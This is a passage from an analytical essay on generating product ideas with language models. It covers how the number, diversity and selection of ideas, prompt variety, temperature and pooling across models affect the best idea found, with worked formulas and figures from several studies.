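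The second link is through the standard deviation of quality, but it is less reliable, because ideas can be very different and equally good. GPT-4's products were far less diverse than the students', yet Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar spread of quality in both pools. With a higher average and a similar spread, GPT-4 should have had the better top ideas, and it did. In the circular-economy contest, by contrast, drawing on a crowd widened the variation in quality at both ends, according to Boussioux (2024) in *GenAI and Creative Problem Solving*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* reports that ideas from one person working with AI often got higher ratings for overall quality and for financial and environmental value. But most of the unusual ideas came from the crowd, including an interlocking brick made of foundry dust and waste plastic.

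In Domanti and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o's ideas and the students' were about equally original on average, but the students produced more of the highly original ones. ChatGPT-4o listed 43.8 uses per object-pair session and the students 15.6, yet human raters gave an originality score of 4 or more to only 6 of the model's 3,548 ideas, compared with 13 of the students' 1,265.

All this assumes that someone can recognise the best idea. Girotra and colleagues list this as a fourth factor, alongside number, mean and variance, and the groups in their experiment were poor at it. If the score used for choosing has a correlation of $c$ with true quality, the expected quality of the chosen idea is only

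$$\mu+c\,\sigma\,m_n.$$

In the example with 100 ideas, the adventurous prompt is better only if $c$ is above about 0.5. The purchase-intent panel probably has a $c$ above that, because a correlation of 0.53 between two sets of ratings implies a $c$ of about $\sqrt{0.53}\approx0.73$. A judge with a $c$ of 0.37, which is how closely the judges in Yu and colleagues' experiment tracked expert ratings of originality, would choose ideas with an average quality of 57.4 from the safe prompt and 56.1 from the adventurous one. Giving up average quality for variety therefore makes sense for a team that will test its ideas on real customers, but much less for someone who will let a model choose.

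### Impractical ideas as starting points

An idea that is useless as it stands might still help the person who reads it, depending on what they do with it. In the flying-car test, the eight-year-old persona proposed magic carpets, which nobody can build. Chang and Li recommend unconventional roles partly because these roles expose users to other people's perspectives, which should make the users more creative.

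No one seems to have tested this directly by giving designers a model's impractical ideas and measuring what they then produce. Related experiments give mixed support. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, ideas that built on an earlier idea were worse on average than those that didn't. But those groups built on ordinary suggestions from colleagues, so the result may not apply to deliberately strange ones.

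Liu and colleagues found that people get more original ideas from a strange source, but these ideas are often less useful. They suggest this is because people tend to copy how the source looks, while models copy how it works. When given a pickle as the source, many people proposed a bumpy green car, while a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches in the paint. Human ideas that borrowed a mechanism were rated more useful than those that borrowed an appearance, though a single researcher coded what each idea borrowed.

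The same would probably hold for the magic carpet. A designer who copies its appearance might put tassels on a car. One who asks what makes a carpet convenient might notice that it needs no runway and rolls up for storage, and then work on a folding vehicle that takes off vertically. The question condition in Maier and colleagues' experiment was somewhat similar, since it followed analogies with questions. The ideas from that condition were better than those of people who worked alone and more diverse than those the model developed, but no more diverse than those from free chat. However, the analogies were meant to be practical, and the experiment didn't separate their effect from that of the questions.

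## How far more samples, more prompts and more models help

The best idea in a pool tends to improve as the pool grows, but only if the extra ideas are new. Someone who wants more ideas can resend a prompt, write several prompts or ask several models. Each method helps less the more often it repeats ideas already in the pool.

### Counting distinct ideas

If idea $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ in each draw, the probability that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore

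$$E[D_n]=\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big].$$

Suppose a prompt can produce ten popular ideas with a probability of 8% each and 200 rare ones with a probability of 0.1% each. A hundred draws will almost certainly include all ten popular ideas but only about 19 of the rare ones, which makes about 29 distinct ideas and 71 repeats. A thousand draws give about 136 distinct ideas, less than five times as many.

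Splitting the hundred draws between two prompts raises the expected number from 29 to about 39 if the second prompt has ten popular ideas of its own and the same rare ones. If the second prompt also has the same popular ideas as the first, the number stays at 29. The table assumes that every prompt has different popular ideas.

| Number of prompts | Distinct ideas in 100 draws | Distinct ideas in 1,000 draws |
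|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 136 |
| 2 | 39 | 146 |
| 10 | 76 | 226 |

A single prompt would need about 400 draws to produce the 76 ideas that ten prompts produce in 100 draws. But each new prompt can add at most its ten popular ideas, and once those have appeared, only more draws help.

The formula treats ideas as independent draws. This fits ideas generated in separate sessions better than ideas generated in a single list, where the model can see what it has already written. Using the formula also requires a rule for when two ideas count as the same.

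### Whether different prompts share their popular ideas

The evidence on whether different prompts produce different ideas seems to conflict. Meincke and colleagues compared the first 50 ideas from different prompts using cosine similarity, found little overlap, and recommended combining pools from several prompts. Chang and Li read the answers to their flying-car prompts and found the same ideas coming back.

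Chang and Li listed only repeats of ideas that they had rated highly for novelty, but the answers they printed contain many more repeats. Twelve of the 16 ideas from the prompt with an example, including vertical take-off, folding wings and lightweight materials, have a counterpart in the template's answer. The child persona with the same example did better, since only about half of its 20 ideas match something in the answers without the child. The rest, such as seats with jet packs, are new. In terms of the formula, the example mostly kept the template's popular ideas, and the persona added some of its own.

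Average similarity can barely detect this kind of overlap. Suppose two prompts returned exactly the same 50 ideas, and the ideas within the list had an average similarity of 0.377, the figure for Meincke and colleagues' plain prompt. Comparing every idea in one list with every idea in the other gives 2,500 pairs, of which only 50 match an idea with itself. The average similarity between the lists would be

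$$\frac{50\times1+2450\times0.377}{2500}\approx0.39.$$

When similarity is averaged over all pairs, two identical lists look hardly more alike than two unrelated ideas from the same list. If Meincke and colleagues averaged this way, as they did within each pool, there could be a lot of overlap despite their low figures.

Their own count of common ideas suggests some overlap. In about 1,200 ideas from their pools, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times and a bedside caddy 25 times, so these three products made up about one idea in 14. The common ideas often came early in an answer, so a user who collects short lists from many prompts would probably get a larger share of them.

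The threshold for counting ideas as repeats also matters. Meincke and colleagues treated two ideas as identical at a similarity of 0.8 or more. Two sewing kits with a similarity of 0.82 therefore count as one idea, while a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion, at 0.74, count as two, although the researchers describe the cushions as almost identical. Someone reading the lists, as Chang and Li did, would probably merge them. The most likely reconciliation is that different prompts return lists that differ overall but share a core of popular ideas, which readers notice even though averages don't show it.

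### How fast a pool runs dry

Meincke and colleagues also estimated how many different ideas a prompt could ever produce. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish: catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many later catches carry a mark. If a prompt has $T$ equally likely ideas, $N$ draws should give about

$$U=T\left(1-e^{-N/T}\right)$$

distinct ones. From the repeat rates after roughly 1,200 ideas (13.8% for the plain prompt and 11.7% for list-and-revise), the researchers estimated totals of about 3,700 and 4,700 ideas.

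A user would see the thousand-idea advantage only after generating a great many ideas. At 1,200 ideas, the difference in repeat rates amounts to only about 25 distinct ideas. In a list of 100, the formula predicts about one repeat for either prompt.

The estimated totals are unreliable because the formula assumes that all ideas are equally likely, and it underestimates the total when some are more popular than others. The invented prompt above has 210 ideas, but the formula would estimate 30 from the 29 distinct ideas in 100 draws, and 137 from the 136 in 1,000 draws.

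Two other features of the test inflate the estimates. The threshold counts near-duplicates such as the cushions as new ideas, and the model generated each run in one long session with its earlier ideas in context, so it could avoid repeating them. The numbers are useful for comparing the two prompts but are a poor measure of how many products GPT-4 could generate.

### Resending a prompt

In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.452 for diversity when each came from a separate session and 0.679 when they came in batches, probably because a model in a separate session has no earlier ideas to avoid.

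By a rough calculation, two fresh sessions give the same first idea about a third of the time, as if GPT-4o were choosing among three equally likely products. The calculation assumes that two sessions return either the same idea, with a similarity of 1, or two ideas as alike as a typical pair from the batches, with a similarity of 0.321. If a share $q$ of pairs match, the average similarity is $q+0.321(1-q)$, which equals the observed 0.548 when $q$ is about 0.33. In reality, some of the similarity probably comes from different products of the same type, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, the invented prompt above seems to assume too much variety, since two of its draws match only 6% of the time.

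People who each ask a chatbot for one answer are in much the same position. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a task from Lee and Chung's experiment in which people invented a toy using a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working without it, and several participants chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The researchers who reanalysed the experiment attributed the overlap partly to participants often typing similar prompts.

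Meincke and colleagues found that selecting from many sessions didn't make the ideas more varied. They ran 40 GPT-4 sessions with the same prompt, put them into ten groups of four, and had the model choose and rework ten ideas for each group. The final 100 ideas had an average similarity of 0.393, slightly higher than the 0.377 for the plain prompt. The selection step may be partly responsible, because it asked for bolder ideas and the model may have made them bolder in similar ways.

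In the plastic-bottle test, word-for-word repeats were common for Gemma 3 and rare for GPT 5.1, but counting them misses repeated ideas that are worded differently. The same problem affects Haase and colleagues' finding, from that test, that banning titles and colons reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points. They conclude that restricting the format also restricted the ideas, but the models may have had the same ideas and fewer ways to phrase them.

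Haase and colleagues suggest that a user who dislikes an answer may be able to rerun the prompt instead of revising it. Rerunning is a weak way to increase novelty. A typical model's average novelty varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the best of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten runs would gain about 0.15 points, and the user would have to identify it. Switching to the creative persona or the cross-domain cues gained about 0.4 points in a single run.

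### Raising the temperature

Temperature changes the probability of each candidate token from $p_k$ to a value proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. Terwiesch and colleagues tested three temperatures on GPT-4o.

| Temperature | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.626 |
| 1 | 0.679 |

The difference between temperatures 0 and 0.5 could easily be chance ($p=0.25$), but the increase at 1 is clear. At temperature 0, the model picks the likeliest token at nearly every step, yet its ideas were still far more varied than those it wrote one per session. Writing ideas in a list, where each can differ from the last, evidently adds more variety than random sampling does.

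The similarity scores probably understate how much a low temperature reduces variety. If the 20 batches of 100 ideas at temperature 0 had been identical, a random 100 of those 2,000 ideas would contain only about 64 different ones, but the duplicates would raise the average similarity by less than 0.01. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0, so the actual number of duplicates would be smaller.

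Raising the temperature to 1.5 gave GPT-4o only eight more category combinations in the fitness experiment by Deng and colleagues. In theory, temperatures above 1 should help more. If the formula applied to whole ideas, 1,000 draws with the invented prompt at a temperature of 1.5 would yield 195 distinct ideas instead of 136.

Raising the temperature garbles text before it produces many new ideas, probably because temperature affects every token, while only a few tokens determine the product. If a high setting spoils 1% of tokens, a 70-token description has about a 50% chance of containing at least one spoiled token. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that output was often unstable at temperatures above 1.

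*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for metaphors. Diversity rose with temperature but levelled off around 0.50, which is 0.04 below the least diverse pool that involved people, and the settings with more diverse output produced less fluent language. Having the models write in each simulated participant's own language rather than always in English also raised diversity, with the largest gain for GPT-4o mini (0.09). No model reached the human range, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved 75.3% of the diversity of the pool that people wrote without AI.

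### Asking several models

Models from different companies might produce different ideas most often. To test this, Terwiesch and colleagues pooled 2,000 product ideas from each of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, then drew 25 at random from each. The mixed pool scored 0.763 for diversity and the students scored 0.773, a difference that could be due to chance ($p=0.09$).

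The scores also reveal how different the models were from one another. In a pool of 100 with 25 ideas per model, 1,200 of the 4,950 pairs come from the same model and 3,750 from different models. The four models score 0.736 on average by themselves, so the average distance between ideas from different models must be about

$$\frac{4950\times0.763-1200\times0.736}{3750}\approx0.772.$$

By this measure, ideas from two different companies' models were as far apart as ideas from two students. But most of these models were already nearly that varied on their own. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756, and mixing in three other models added only 0.007, which is within the margin of error. Pooling looks more useful for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since a person who happened to choose Claude Sonnet 3.5 would have scored 0.682.

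Pooling works much less well for short answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time from 15 models, yet the river metaphor still dominated. Each answer gave one metaphor, so the pool contained only first ideas, which are the most likely to coincide. Pooling long lists should work better, though ideas in the *IDEAFix* tests stayed similar across five models even with lists.

The four models in the mixed pool date from 2024 and early 2025, and the result may not carry over to current ones. Without a persona, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each covered fewer category combinations than GPT-4o. Pooling is now more useful if the two cover different combinations, and less useful if post-training has pushed them toward the same products. Merging their fitness ideas and labelling them with Deng and colleagues' categories would settle this for that task. Trying several models costs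 little, and Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be foolish not to try five.

### From a hundred ideas to a thousand

Generating more ideas from the same source doesn't change the average distance between them, because the new pairs are like the old ones. To see what extra ideas contribute, Terwiesch and colleagues measured coverage. For each of the 200 student ideas, they found the closest idea in a pool of GPT-4o ideas, then enlarged the pool and repeated the search.

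| GPT-4o ideas in the pool | Average distance from a student idea to the nearest one | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

Coverage was still improving at 1,000 ideas. The largest distance fell more slowly than the average, so GPT-4o rarely produces ideas close to some of the students' ideas.

Terwiesch and colleagues describe coverage as approaching the human level, which seems too generous. The average distance between a student idea and its closest match among 1,000 machine ideas was 0.478, which means a similarity of 0.522. The typical pair was therefore no more similar than a wristband that charges phones and a belt with storage pockets, which have a similarity of 0.55 in Meincke and colleagues' examples, using the same family of embeddings. Some of the distance comes from the students' more varied wording, but probably not most of it.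 The test also doesn't measure how closely a second group of students' ideas would match those of the first, and the claim needs that benchmark.

Progress beyond 1,000 ideas is likely to be slow. If each tenfold increase in the number of ideas brought the average distance down by another 0.068, GPT-4o would need more than ten million ideas before the typical student idea had a match at the 0.8 threshold. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, but it suggests that generating more ideas is a poor way to reach the ones people think of. Missing those ideas may not matter much, since the student ideas furthest from anything GPT-4 proposed tended to appeal less to buyers.

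A large pool is more useful if someone selects from it for variety. Meincke and colleagues wrote a program that starts with one random idea and keeps adding whichever idea raises the average similarity least. The 100 ideas it chose had an average similarity of 0.144, well below the students' 0.243. The comparison favours the program, because it selected ideas by the same measure used to score them, and nobody selected the student ideas in this way. The program also ignores quality and may favour oddly worded entries. Still, the result shows that a pool of similar ideas can contain a set of 100 that is more varied than a random sample.

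### What each lever adds to the others

Terwiesch and colleagues mostly tested these methods one at a time, so the methods' combined effect is partly guesswork. Using a different student persona in each session gained 0.078 over GPT-4o's plain prompt, and using different constraints gained 0.056. These gains can't simply be added together, because the whole gap between the plain prompt and the students was only 0.094.

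The first thing to try is asking for a list, which requires nothing extra and brought the largest gain. The second is changing something relevant between sessions. With varied personas, the gap in variety between GPT-4o's ideas and the students' was only 0.016, so adding more models could improve this measure very little unless the pooled ideas became more varied than the students'. Someone who can't vary the prompts, or doesn't know which model suits the task, has more to gain from pooling models.

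Category counts have more room to improve. Adding list-and-revise to random personas raised GPT-4o's count from 190 combinations to 240, but further ideas in a session still added new categories at only about a third of the maximum rate. A user who already sets temperature to 1 can gain little more by changing it.

Extra draws add more distinct ideas when the prompts vary. In the invented example, going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 107 distinct ideas with one prompt and 150 with ten. The limit is then how well the best ideas can be picked out. If quality follows a bell curve and no idea repeats, the best of 1,000 ideas is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, 0.73 higher than the best of 100. A consumer panel whose ratings correlate 0.73 with true quality would capture about 0.53 standard deviations of that gain, and a model judge with a correlation of 0.37 would capture only about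 0.27.
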